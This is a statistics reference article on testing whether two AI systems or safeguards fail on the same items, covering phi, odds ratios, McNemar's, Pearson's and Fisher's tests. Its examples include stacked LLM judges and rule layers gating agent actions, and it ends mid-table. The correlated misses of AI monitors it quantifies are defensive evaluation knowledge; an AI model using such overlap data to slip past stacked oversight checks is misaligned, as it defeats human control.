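# Statistical tests for dependence between failures in paired evaluations of AI systems

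## Paired failures and what it means for them to be dependent

Statistical tests for dependence between failures assess whether two AI systems fail on the same test items more often than their separate failure rates predict. They apply to paired evaluations, in which an evaluator scores two systems on the same items, so every item yields two outcomes. A failure is whichever binary outcome the evaluator counts, such as a wrong answer on a benchmark or a harmful case that a safeguard lets through (a miss).

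Paired evaluations are common. Public leaderboards run many models on the same set of prompts, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analyses the resulting rankings. Researchers who combine classifiers have long wanted to know whether the members make the same mistakes, and *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten statistics for measuring this. The question has recently become practical for language model safeguards, because developers stack several of them in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

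### The two-by-two table

Suppose an evaluator runs two safeguards on n harmful items. Each item falls into one of four cells:

| | Second misses | Second catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First misses** | a | b | a + b |
| **First catches** | c | d | c + d |
| **Total** | a + c | b + d | n |

The first safeguard's failure rate is p₁ = (a + b)/n, and the second's is p₂ = (a + c)/n. The a items in the top left are joint failures, so the joint failure rate is a/n. The b + c items that exactly one safeguard misses are discordant. Independence means that the joint failure rate equals p₁p₂, in which case we would expect about (a + b)(a + c)/n joint failures.

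Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, provides a real example in which the safeguards are gates that inspect an AI agent's action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One gate is a layer of 174 fixed text patterns. The others are "judges", language models that return a verdict on the proposed action. Yang ran the gates on 560 actions that should be blocked, with no attacker adapting to them, and for these figures counted a referral to a human as a catch. The cells below are derived from the paper's miss rates and joint counts.

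| | Rule layer and a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss (a) | 7 | 29 |
| Only the first misses (b) | 68 | 30 |
| Only the second misses (c) | 52 | 30 |
| Neither misses (d) | 433 | 471 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 7.9 | 6.2 |

The rule layer misses 13.4% of the actions and the judge misses 10.5%, and both miss the same action about as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two judges together let through four times as many actions as the rule layer and judge do, even though each judge misses 10.5%, which makes their average miss rate slightly lower.

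### Why dependence matters

Engineers justify stacked safeguards by multiplying their miss rates, but the product is the probability that all of them fail only if the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If each protection fails exactly when the others do, the probability is still 0.1, ten times that of a single protection that fails with probability 0.01.

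*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes the chance that both components fail from the chance that at least one does. When failures tend to coincide, multiplication understates the former and overstates the latter. The share of items with any failure is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint failure rate, so for fixed p₁ and p₂, more overlap means fewer items are affected. Overlap therefore helps a chain in which every component must work, but it harms a backup, which has to work when the other component fails.

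### The phi coefficient and the joint failure rate

A single number, the phi coefficient φ, connects the two failure rates to the joint failure rate. It is the ordinary correlation between two binary outcomes. Let X₁ equal 1 on items that the first system fails and 0 elsewhere, and define X₂ in the same way for the second system. The average of X₁ is p₁ and the average of X₂ is p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only where both fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. The covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, is then

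joint failure rate − p₁p₂.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the variance of X₁ is p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁), and likewise for X₂. Hence

φ = (joint failure rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

which is the definition in *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017). Rearranging it gives the identity on which much of the subject rests:

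joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful items and φ = 0, they both miss the same 1% of items, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If φ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. A correlation that many people would call modest therefore nearly quadruples the joint misses.

For a given positive φ, the ratio of the joint failure rate to the independence prediction grows as failures become rarer. When both systems have the same failure rate p, this ratio is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p. With φ still at 0.3 and miss rates of 1% each, the joint miss rate is about 0.31%, some 31 times the predicted 0.01%. A reader therefore needs the failure rates as well as φ to tell how inaccurate the independence prediction is.

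*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to safeguards around a language model and adds two cautions. First, a second safeguard can still help when φ is positive. In the example, it cuts the misses from 10% to 3.7%, whereas independence would have cut them to 1%. Second, the identity describes two safeguards that receive the same input side by side. In many deployed systems, safeguards run in sequence, and an earlier one may rewrite the prompt before a later one receives it. When that happens, a side-by-side test may not predict what the assembled system lets through.

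In terms of the table, the same coefficient is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

The correlation is 0.43 for Yang's two judges and −0.02 for the rule layer and the judge. It is the same whether the evaluator codes failures or successes as 1, as long as both systems get the same coding. Kuncheva and Whitaker code a correct answer as 1, so they write N⁰⁰ for the count of joint failures, which is a in this notation. They call joint failures as a share of all items the "double fault".

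### The odds ratio, and why φ has a ceiling

The odds ratio measures the same association on a different scale. The odds that the second system fails are a to b among items the first system fails, and c to d among items the first gets right. The ratio of these odds is ad/bc, which equals 1 under independence. With two 10% miss rates and φ = 0.3, a thousand items would split into a = 37, b = 63, c = 63 and d = 837, giving an odds ratio of about 7.8. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, show that the odds ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the joint failure rate exceeds the product of the two separate rates, so φ and the odds ratio always indicate the same direction of dependence.

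They can disagree on its strength, because the failure rates limit how large φ can get. Two systems cannot fail together more often than the more accurate one fails at all. If p₁ ≤ p₂, the joint failure rate is therefore at most p₁, and putting p₁ in its place in the definition of φ gives

maximum φ = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ).

This maximum equals 1 only when the two failure rates are equal. For rates of 5% and 20% it is √(0.04/0.19), or 0.46. In a thousand items, that corresponds to 50 joint failures, no item that only the more accurate system fails, and 150 that only the other fails. The more accurate system adds a great deal as a partner to the weaker one, but the weaker one adds nothing in return because it fails every item its partner fails. Someone reading φ on the usual scale from 0 to 1 would take this maximum of 0.46 for moderate dependence.

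φ also has a lower limit, which is close to zero when failures are rare. The joint failure rate cannot fall below zero, so two systems with 10% failure rates cannot have a φ lower than −0.11, even if they never fail together. Kotawala gives both limits in terms of accuracies and restricts all calculations to correlations within those limits. When a study of rare failures reports many small negative values and a few large positive ones, the negative values could not have been much lower.

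One response is to divide φ by its maximum. Yang reports this ratio next to the raw value because the rule layer and the judges miss at different rates. Olivier and Bell mention the same adjustment but warn about using it when the two rates are far apart. They prefer the odds ratio, whose range does not depend on the separate rates. However, the odds ratio can be unstable when an evaluator has few failures. If b or c is zero, as in the example with rates of 5% and 20%, the odds ratio is infinite, and moving a single item from one cell to another can make it finite. One also needs p₁ and p₂ to get the joint failure rate from an odds ratio. It seems safest to publish all four counts, from which anyone can compute either measure.

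### Three different questions about one table

An evaluator might want to know whether two systems fail equally often, whether they fail on the same items, or whether their failures still coincide among items of equal difficulty. Much confusion in this area comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Whether the systems fail equally often depends only on the discordant items. The failure rates are (a + b)/n and (a + c)/n, which are equal when b = c, whatever a is. McNemar's test compares these rates, and Kotawala uses it to decide whether a gap between two models on a leaderboard is larger than sampling noise.

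Whether the failures coincide depends on how a compares with (a + b)(a + c)/n, the count expected under independence. A test of association makes this comparison, with independence as its null hypothesis. Yang's data show that equality of miss rates and overlap between misses are separate properties. The two judges have identical miss rates and strongly overlapping misses. The rule layer and the judge have somewhat different rates, 75 misses against 59, and no visible overlap beyond the expected amount.

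The four counts alone are not enough to tell whether failures are conditionally independent, meaning unrelated among equally difficult items. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) distinguishes this from overall independence, using a program that writes code and another that checks it. Each program has some probability of failing on a given item. Even if the two fail independently on each item, their overall joint failure rate exceeds the product of their average failure rates whenever both probabilities rise on the same items. A large φ therefore shows that the two systems fail together on this collection of items, which is what matters for predicting joint misses on similar items, but it does not show why.

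### The vocabulary of testing

The counts in a table vary from one set of items to the next, so the count *a* may exceed its expected value by chance. Kotawala treats the prompts in an evaluation as a random sample from a larger population of prompts, and points out that without this step there is nothing to test, because the result on exactly those items is a fixed number. The same holds for overlap. Yang's two judges missed 29 actions together, and a test is needed only to infer how such judges would do on other actions of the same kind.

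Suppose, unrealistically, that an evaluator knows that two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful items in the long run, and tries both on 100 harmful items. The evaluator looks for evidence against the null hypothesis, which here is that the misses are independent. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected number of joint misses is 1.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from that expectation as the observed one. Three or more joint misses would occur about 8% of the time, so observing three gives a p-value of 0.08; observing four gives 0.02. (Both values count only departures toward too many joint misses.) Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against two common misreadings. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that independence has a 2% chance of being true, because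 the calculation assumes independence. The calculation also relies on other assumptions, including that the items are separate draws and that nobody picked this pair of safeguards out of many because its overlap looked striking. A small p-value may mean that one of those assumptions is false.

An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no verdict fixes a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The false positive rate is how often this procedure rejects a null hypothesis that is true. In the example, the evaluator would reject at four or more joint misses, and would wrongly report dependence about 1.8% of the time when failures are independent. This rate is below the 5% limit because joint misses come in whole numbers, and rejecting at three or more would push the rate above 5%.

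Power is how often the procedure rejects the null hypothesis when a specified departure from it exists. If φ is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7% and the expected number of joint misses is 3.7, but the four or more needed to reject occur in only about 51% of such evaluations. So with 100 items, an evaluator has a roughly even chance of overlooking a dependence that nearly quadruples the joint misses. Detection is harder in real evaluations, because the evaluator has to estimate the two failure rates from the same table.

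## McNemar's test compares failure rates, not coincidence of failures

Evaluators often run McNemar's test on a paired table to assess whether two systems' failure rates differ, but the test cannot detect that their failures coincide, however many items are used. The psychologist Quinn McNemar gave formulas for judging the difference between two correlated proportions in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947). The proportions are correlated because the same people, or in our case the same test items, supply both, and the test accounts for this correlation when judging whether they differ.

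### How the statistic works

Subtracting one failure rate from the other cancels a and leaves (b − c)/n, so comparing the failure rates means comparing b with c.

Suppose the two systems have equal failure rates in the long run. A discordant item is then as likely to be one that only the first system fails as one that only the second fails. Among m = b + c discordant items, b therefore behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin, with mean m/2 and variance m/4. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives

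z = (b − m/2) / √(m/4) = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and squaring this gives McNemar's statistic:

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the failure rates are equal and m is not too small, the statistic approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so an evaluator using the usual 5% significance level rejects equal failure rates when the statistic is above 3.84.

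Neither a nor d appears in the formula. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates this with an invented comparison of two methods on 20 problems. Both methods solve 7 problems and both fail 4. Only the new method solves 8, and only the old method solves 1. The test uses only the 9 discordant problems and sets aside the 11 on which the methods agree.

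Other recent papers justify this similarly. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out that items on which two measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, calls such items "uninformative" and excludes them. Both are right because they are comparing accuracy, but for someone who wants to know whether two safeguards miss the same cases, the joint failures are the most important items in the table.

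### Two tables with opposite results

The two invented evaluations below have 1,000 items each. Pearson's chi-square, the standard statistic for testing association, measures how far the four counts are from the counts expected if the failures were independent.

| | Equal rates, overlapping failures | Unequal rates, independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail (a) | 40 | 10 |
| Only the first fails (b) | 60 | 190 |
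| Only the second fails (c) | 60 | 40 |
| Neither fails (d) | 840 | 760 |
| Failure rates | 10% and 10% | 20% and 5% |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 10 | 10 |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 97.8 |
| Pearson's chi-square | 111 | 0 |

In the left-hand evaluation, the systems fail together four times as often as expected under independence, yet McNemar's statistic is at its minimum. An evaluator who read this as evidence of independence would expect 10 joint failures in the next thousand items and get about 40. In the right-hand evaluation, the number of joint failures is exactly what independence would produce, yet McNemar's statistic is far above 3.84. An evaluator who read this as evidence of dependence might reject a pair of safeguards that work together as well as expected from their separate miss rates.

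We can also hold b and c at 60 and move items between the other two cells. With a = 0, the systems never fail together and φ is −0.06. With a = 40, φ is 0.33, and with a = 440 and d = 440, it is 0.76. McNemar's statistic is 0 in all three cases, although the systems would be excellent backups for each other in the first case and poor ones in the last. If the two systems fail exactly the same items, which is the strongest dependence possible, b and c are both zero, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the test gives no result.

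In real data from Yang's measurements of safeguards, McNemar's test also fails to distinguish a redundant pair from a complementary one. The statistic is 0 for the two judges, whose misses overlap heavily, and 2.1 for the rule layer and the judge, whose misses do not. Neither value is significant.

### What overlap does to a comparison of rates

Overlap still affects the result of McNemar's test, which may be why people sometimes say the test "accounts for" dependence. If the failure rates are fixed, each additional joint failure removes one item from b and one from c. The difference b − c stays the same while b + c shrinks, so the statistic grows.

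mlxtend's *mcnemar*, the documentation for a function in a Python machine-learning library, contains a good example. Two classifiers are 99.7% and 99.6% accurate on 10,000 items, which means 30 failures against 40. In one version of the data they share 29 failures, leaving discordant counts of 1 and 11. In the other version they share 15, leaving 15 and 25. The documentation reports a p-value of 0.006 for the first version and 0.155 for the second, using an exact test for the first and a corrected approximation for the second. The failure rates are identical in both versions, but the larger overlap makes the difference between them easier to distinguish from noise.

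Neither p-value measures how much the failures overlap. If the failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 30 × 40/10,000, or 0.12, so both 29 and 15 are far more than expected. In the second version, the test finds no significant difference in failure rates, although the classifiers fail together 125 times as often as independence predicts.

The same effect reduces the number of test items needed. The variance of the difference between two outcomes is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so positive dependence makes the difference less noisy. Kotawala calculated how many questions are needed to separate pairs of language models in 40 leaderboard comparisons. The paired formula gave a number smaller by a median factor of 2.15 than a formula that treats the two models' results as unrelated. Positive dependence therefore helps in ranking two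 systems, although it is harmful when they are meant to back each other up.

### Is a chi-square test wrong for paired data?

For paired data, McNemar's test is the right replacement for a chi-square test when comparing failure rates, but the wrong one for finding out whether failures coincide. Many guides recommend it whenever the data are paired. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI models, contrasts the two tests because the simple chi-square test "assumes independence across observations". This advice doesn't suit both purposes because the same paired data can be arranged in two different tables.

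Navarro and Foxcroft, in *The McNemar test*, show both arrangements. A party asks 100 people whether they intend to vote for it, shows them its advertisements and asks again. Thirty say yes before and ten say yes afterwards. The first table has a column for each occasion and a row for each answer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 10 |
| No | 70 | 90 |

This table holds 200 answers from 100 people. A chi-square test treats them as 200 separate draws, which they are not, since a person who says yes the first time is more likely to say yes the second time. Navarro and Foxcroft therefore rearrange the data so that each person appears once:

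| | After: yes | After: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Before: yes** | 5 | 25 |
| **Before: no** | 5 | 65 |

McNemar's statistic compares the 25 people who turned away from the party with the 5 who turned towards it. It equals 13.3, which is strong evidence that support fell.

The objection to the chi-square test applies only to the first table. In the second, each person is counted once, in one cell, so a chi-square test of independence is valid. It tests whether people who said yes before the advertisements were more likely than the others to say yes afterwards. Of the 30 who first said yes, 5 did so again (17%), compared with 5 of the 70 who first said no (7%). The chi-square statistic is 2.1, with a p-value of about 0.15, so there is no clear evidence of an association. The p-value is approximate because independence predicts only 3 people in the top-left cell. The advertisements changed the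 overall level of support, and people's earlier answers only weakly predicted their later ones.

For AI systems, the equivalent of the first table would list 2n outcomes by system and result. With mlxtend's classifiers, one fails on 30 of 10,000 items and the other on 40, so a chi-square test on this table gives 1.4 however many failures the two share. The test addresses whether the failure rates differ, but it uses the wrong variance because it discards the pairing. The second table is the two-by-two table that this reference uses throughout. A chi-square test on it requires the items to be separate draws, but it does not require the two outcomes on one item to be unrelated, because that is the hypothesis under test.

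Both tests also work on larger tables. In *What's the Difference Between McNemar and Independence?*, Navarro applies them to the suits that 200 people chose when they each picked two cards. An extension of McNemar's test to four categories gives a statistic of 16.0 with 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.014), which indicates that the popularity of the suits changed between the first and second choices. A chi-square test of independence on the same counts gives 29.2 with 9 degrees of freedom (p = 0.0006), which indicates that people's second choice depended on their first.

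### Conditional independence within a single item

Statistics textbooks add to the confusion by linking McNemar's test with "conditional independence". Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain that the Mantel-Haenszel statistic, a standard tool for testing conditional independence, equals McNemar's statistic when each pair is its own group. They describe the hypothesis as conditional independence between the two outcomes of a pair. A reader could easily misread this as saying that McNemar's test shows whether two systems' failures are unrelated once difficulty is held fixed.

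The calculation shows why this reading is mistaken. The Mantel-Haenszel test adds up evidence from many two-by-two tables. Here each item has its own table, with a row for each system and columns for failing and not failing, so each table contains just two outcomes, one per system. If it makes no difference which system produced which outcome, the first system should account, on average, for half of the failures on each item.

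Items that both systems fail or both pass add nothing to the statistic, because the first system's number of failures on each is fixed at one or zero and equals its expected value. On a discordant item, the first system has either one failure or none, with an expected value of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. If only the first system fails on b items and only the second fails on c, the first system's failures exceed their expected number by (b − c)/2, and the variance of this excess is (b + c)/4. Squaring the excess and dividing by the variance gives McNemar's statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c).

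The independence here is between the outcome and the system that produced it. It holds when swapping the two systems' names would make no difference, so it is a claim about equal performance. A single item cannot show whether the systems' failures are related, because it supplies only one outcome from each system. To find out whether failures are unrelated among equally difficult items, an evaluator has to put many items of similar difficulty into each group and compare the two systems' outcomes within it.

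### Four ways to calculate the p-value

McNemar's test has several versions, all of which compare b with c. The asymptotic version, derived above, compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with the chi-square distribution, which is a continuous approximation for a count that can only take whole values.

The continuity-corrected version, which Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

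This makes the p-value larger whenever b and c differ, and brings the smooth approximation closer to the exact binomial calculation.

The exact version uses the coin-tossing probabilities directly. In the invented comparison of 20 problems, the 9 discordant problems split 8 to 1. Nine tosses have 512 equally likely sequences, of which 10 contain at least eight heads. Doubling 10/512 to include splits at least as lopsided in the other direction gives p = 0.039.

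The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. The probability of exactly eight heads is 9/512, so the mid-p value is 20/512 − 9/512 = 11/512, or 0.021.

The next table shows the results of all four for this example and for two medical datasets from Fagerland and colleagues. The first dataset records whether 21 children had a lung complication before and after a stem cell transplant. The second records whether 161 myeloma patients had a complete response before and after further treatment.

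| Version | 20 problems (8 against 1) | Children (7 against 1) | Myeloma patients (16 against 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.055 |
| Exact | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Mid-p | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.035 |

In both medical datasets, whether the p-value falls below 0.05 depends on which version of the test is used. The second dataset has 161 patients, but how much the versions differ depends on the number of discordant patients, which is only 22.

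The same limit applies when failures are rare. Even if all the discordant items favour one system, the asymptotic version needs at least four of them to reach p = 0.05, the mid-p version needs five, and the exact and corrected versions need six. If the two systems disagree on only three items, none of these versions can reach p = 0.05, even in an evaluation of ten thousand items.

### How the versions compare

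The traditional advice is to use the asymptotic version in large samples and the exact version in small ones. Fagerland and colleagues tested this advice by calculating how often each version rejects at the 5% level when the two rates are equal. They enumerated every possible table instead of simulating random ones, so their results contain no sampling error. They used 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 values of the common rate from 0 to 1, and odds ratios of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, giving 9,595 scenarios.

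They also included a fifth test, the exact unconditional test, which considers all tables with the same total number of pairs and takes the largest p-value that any underlying share of discordant pairs could produce. It uses the number of concordant pairs but not how they divide between a and d, so it cannot detect coincidence of failures either.

The last column below gives the number of pairs needed for 80% power when the two rates differ by 25 percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of settings.

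| Version | Mean false positive rate | Highest false positive rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.37% | 29% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 0% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 0% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 0% | 43 |

The exact and corrected versions have false positive rates well below the nominal 5%, which reduces their power. With 10 to 30 pairs, their mean rate was only 0.9%. The asymptotic version exceeded 5% in many scenarios, but never by more than 0.37 percentage points. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and needed about as few pairs as the asymptotic one. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version for general use, accept the asymptotic one if small violations are tolerable, and advise against ever using the exact or corrected versions.

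The averages give a lot of weight to rates near 0 and 1, where all the versions become strict. Fagerland and colleagues caution that false positive rates in typical medical studies are probably closer to 5%. But failure rates near 0 are common in tests of safeguards, so the low averages may be more relevant there than in medicine.

An evaluator who wants the false positive rate to stay within 5% for the number of discordant items actually obtained has a reason to use the exact version. The asymptotic version can exceed that limit. With exactly four discordant items, it rejects if all four favour the same system, which happens one time in eight when the failure rates are equal. Its overall false positive rate stays near 5% because the number of discordant items varies between evaluations, and it never rejects with three or fewer. For most purposes, though, the exact version seems to lose too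 much power, and mid-p is the more sensible default.

The study's design also confirms that McNemar's test is meant to compare two rates. In four of the five odds-ratio settings, the paired outcomes were associated, in some scenarios strongly, but the two rates were equal. Fagerland and colleagues therefore correctly counted every rejection as a false positive, so a test that rejected more often as the association grew would have failed their evaluation.

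The versions give more similar results as the number of items grows. Kotawala simulated 500 items per evaluation with accuracies from 50% to 90%, and every version's false positive rate stayed within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the difference between two models was large enough for a theoretical power of 80%, the median power was 79% for the asymptotic and mid-p versions and 76% for the other two. The choice of version can still matter when the p-value is close to 0.05. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 percentage points, and the p-value is 0.049 with the asymptotic version and 0.054 with the exact version.

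AI evaluators still commonly use the two versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject. The Ukrainian grammar study uses the continuity correction, and the Yiddish one uses the exact test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test below 25 discordant items and the corrected test above that. mlxtend applies the correction by default and recommends the exact test below 25 discordant items. These choices cause evaluators to miss some real differences between models, though they produce few false claims that one model is better than another.

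### When McNemar's test is the right one

McNemar's test suits any question about which of two systems fails less often on the same items. An evaluator might use it to choose which of two safeguards to deploy, or to check whether a model update fixes more answers than it breaks. The test also works for two ways of scoring one model, as in the Ukrainian study, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences with its answers to direct questions.

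The test's conclusion applies only to the two systems tested. Comparing the methods used to train them also requires allowing for variation between training runs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Block-regularized 5 × 2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*, point out that a single split into training and validation data gives unstable error rates and therefore low power. They combine the tables from ten such splits into one.

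For three or more systems, the corresponding test is Cochran's Q, which JMP's *Cochran’s Q Test* (2021) describes as an extension of McNemar's test. Its null hypothesis is that all the failure rates are equal. Let k be the number of systems, Gⱼ the number of items that system j fails, and Lᵢ the number of systems that fail item i. Then

Q = (k − 1) · [k ΣGⱼ² − (ΣGⱼ)²] / [k ΣLᵢ − ΣLᵢ²].

With two systems, the numerator reduces to (b − c)² and the denominator to b + c, so Q equals McNemar's statistic. An item that every system fails has Lᵢ = k and adds k² − k² = 0 to the denominator. It also raises every Gⱼ by one, so the differences between them, and therefore the numerator, do not change. Tate and Brown, in *Note on the cochran Q test*, complained that secondary sources often failed to recognise that items with all successes or all failures do not affect Q, and called this the most common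 mistake. In a test of three stacked safeguards, the harmful cases that all three miss would therefore not affect the result.

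## Chi-square and exact tests of association when joint failures are few

McNemar's test compares failure rates, so an evaluator who wants to know whether failures coincide needs a test of association instead. The usual choices are Pearson's chi-square, with or without Yates's correction, and Fisher's exact test. They agree when joint failures are plentiful. When there are only a few, they can give opposite verdicts on the same table, as in this invented evaluation of two safeguards on 50 harmful items:

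| | Second misses | Second catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First misses** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **First catches** | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| **Total** | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If the safeguards failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 5 × 5/50 = 0.5, but the observed number is two. The correlation φ is 1/3. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.018, which is significant at the 5% level. Yates's correction raises it to 0.116, and Fisher's exact test gives 0.072.

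### Pearson's chi-square

To calculate Pearson's statistic, one squares the difference between each count and its expected value under independence, divides by that expected value and adds up the four results. The expected counts here are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 40.5, and every observed count differs from its expected value by 1.5. The differences are always equal in a two-by-two table, because once the totals are known, one cell determines the other three. The statistic is therefore

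1.5² × (1/0.5 + 1/4.5 + 1/4.5 + 1/40.5) = 5.56.

The joint misses contribute 4.5 of this, because their expected count is so small. A shorter formula gives the same number and shows that the statistic is φ² multiplied by the number of items:

n(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = nφ².

If the failures are independent and the expected counts are large, the statistic approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, recounts that Karl Pearson, who introduced the test in 1900, believed it had three. Using three would raise the p-value from 0.018 to 0.135. R. A. Fisher corrected the error in 1922.

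The chi-square test is simple to apply when there are many failures. The statistic is 104 for Yang's two judges, so chance does not plausibly explain the overlap in their failures. For the rule layer and the judge, the statistic is 0.13, with a p-value of 0.72.

### Yates's correction

Yates's correction has the same purpose as the continuity correction to McNemar's test. In 1934 Frank Yates proposed subtracting 1/2 from each of Pearson's differences before squaring it, which amounts to starting the tail for "two or more" at 1.5. In the example, the differences shrink from 1.5 to 1, the statistic falls to 2.47, and the p-value rises to 0.116.

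Yates designed the correction to approximate Fisher's exact test when exact calculation was laborious. The approximation is often close. *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test* (2010) discusses a table of 26 observations for which the corrected p-value is 0.1123 and Fisher's is 0.1107, while the uncorrected test gives 0.0472. However, the approximation is poor when the expected count is small and the distribution is lopsided, and computers have made it unnecessary.

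### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's test needs no approximation. It holds each safeguard's misses fixed at five and calculates how often the two sets of five would overlap by chance.

There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five items out of 50. If the misses are independent, the second safeguard's five misses are equally likely to be any of these sets. A set with exactly two joint misses contains two of the five items that the first safeguard misses and three of the 45 that it catches. There are 10 ways to choose the two and 14,190 ways to choose the three, so the probability is 10 × 14,190/2,118,760, or 6.7%. The probabilities of each possible number of joint misses, calculated this way, form the hypergeometric distribution.

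The same result follows from the long-run failure rates p₁ and p₂, even though nobody knows them. Under independence, the probability of a whole table is

n!/(a! b! c! d!) × p₁^(a+b) (1 − p₁)^(c+d) × p₂^(a+c) (1 − p₂)^(b+d).

The exponents are the failure and success totals of the two systems. All tables with the same totals share the same powers, so these cancel when we ask how likely one such table is compared with the others. What remains is

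probability of a = (a + b)! (c + d)! (a + c)! (b + d)! / (n! a! b! c! d!).

Conditioning on the total removes the unknown rate from the calculation, as *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) explains for two groups of patients.

Fisher's p-value is the total probability of the observed table and all tables that are no more likely. The probability of two joint misses is 6.7%, and the probability of three, four or five is 0.5% in total, so the p-value is 0.072. The mid-p value, which includes only half of the 6.7%, is 0.038. The next table shows each method's result for other numbers of joint misses.

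| Joint misses | Probability under independence | Pearson | Yates | Fisher | Fisher mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 0.432 | 1 | 1 | 0.712 |
| 1 | 35.2% | 0.432 | 1 | 0.423 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.018 | 0.116 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Four or five joint misses would occur about once in 10,000 such evaluations.

### Shuffling one system's outcomes

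An evaluator can get Fisher's p-value without the formula by keeping the first safeguard's outcomes in place, repeatedly shuffling the second's across the 50 items, and finding the share of shuffles with at least as many joint misses as observed. Each shuffle places the second safeguard's five misses on a random set of items, so the number of joint misses follows the hypergeometric distribution. Going through every possible set would reproduce the p-value of 0.072, while 10,000 random shuffles would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.003.

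The evaluator can record the joint misses, φ or the odds ratio after each shuffle. With the totals fixed, all three rise together, so the share of shuffles with at least as much overlap is the same whichever one is used.

It matters which outcomes the evaluator shuffles. Randomly swapping the two safeguards' outcomes within each item leaves the joint misses unchanged and changes only which safeguard is recorded as missing each discordant item. This reproduces the exact version of McNemar's test.

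*What is a randomization test?* (2022) distinguishes cases in which an experimenter assigned something at random from those in which the analyst only treats the data that way, and calls the latter quasi-randomization tests. Shuffling the results of a paired evaluation is a quasi-randomization test because nobody assigns failures to items at random. The shuffle therefore relies on the items being independent draws, as the chi-square test does.

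### How often each test is wrong

The probabilities above also give each test's false positive rate. When each safeguard misses five of 50 items, Pearson's test at the 5% level rejects independence if there are two or more joint misses, which happens 7.2% of the time when the misses are independent. Fisher's test rejects at three or more, which happens 0.5% of the time. With these totals, Pearson's test therefore rejects too often, while Fisher's false positive rate is about a tenth of the chosen 5%.

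Fisher's test is stricter than Pearson's, so it has less power to detect dependence. Suppose the odds ratio is 7.8, which corresponds to φ = 0.3 when both miss rates are 10%. To get the probability of each table under this dependence, we multiply its probability under independence by 7.8^a, where a is the number of joint failures, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Fisher's test then detects the dependence 26% of the time and Pearson's 67%.

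These rates apply to evaluations in which each safeguard misses exactly five items. An evaluator planning a test doesn't know the totals in advance, so the last column below averages over all possible totals for 50 items when both long-run miss rates are 10%. Evaluations in which either safeguard misses nothing count as failures to reject.

| Test | Rejects at | False positives, five misses each | Power, five misses each | False positives, only n fixed |
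|---|---|---|---|---|
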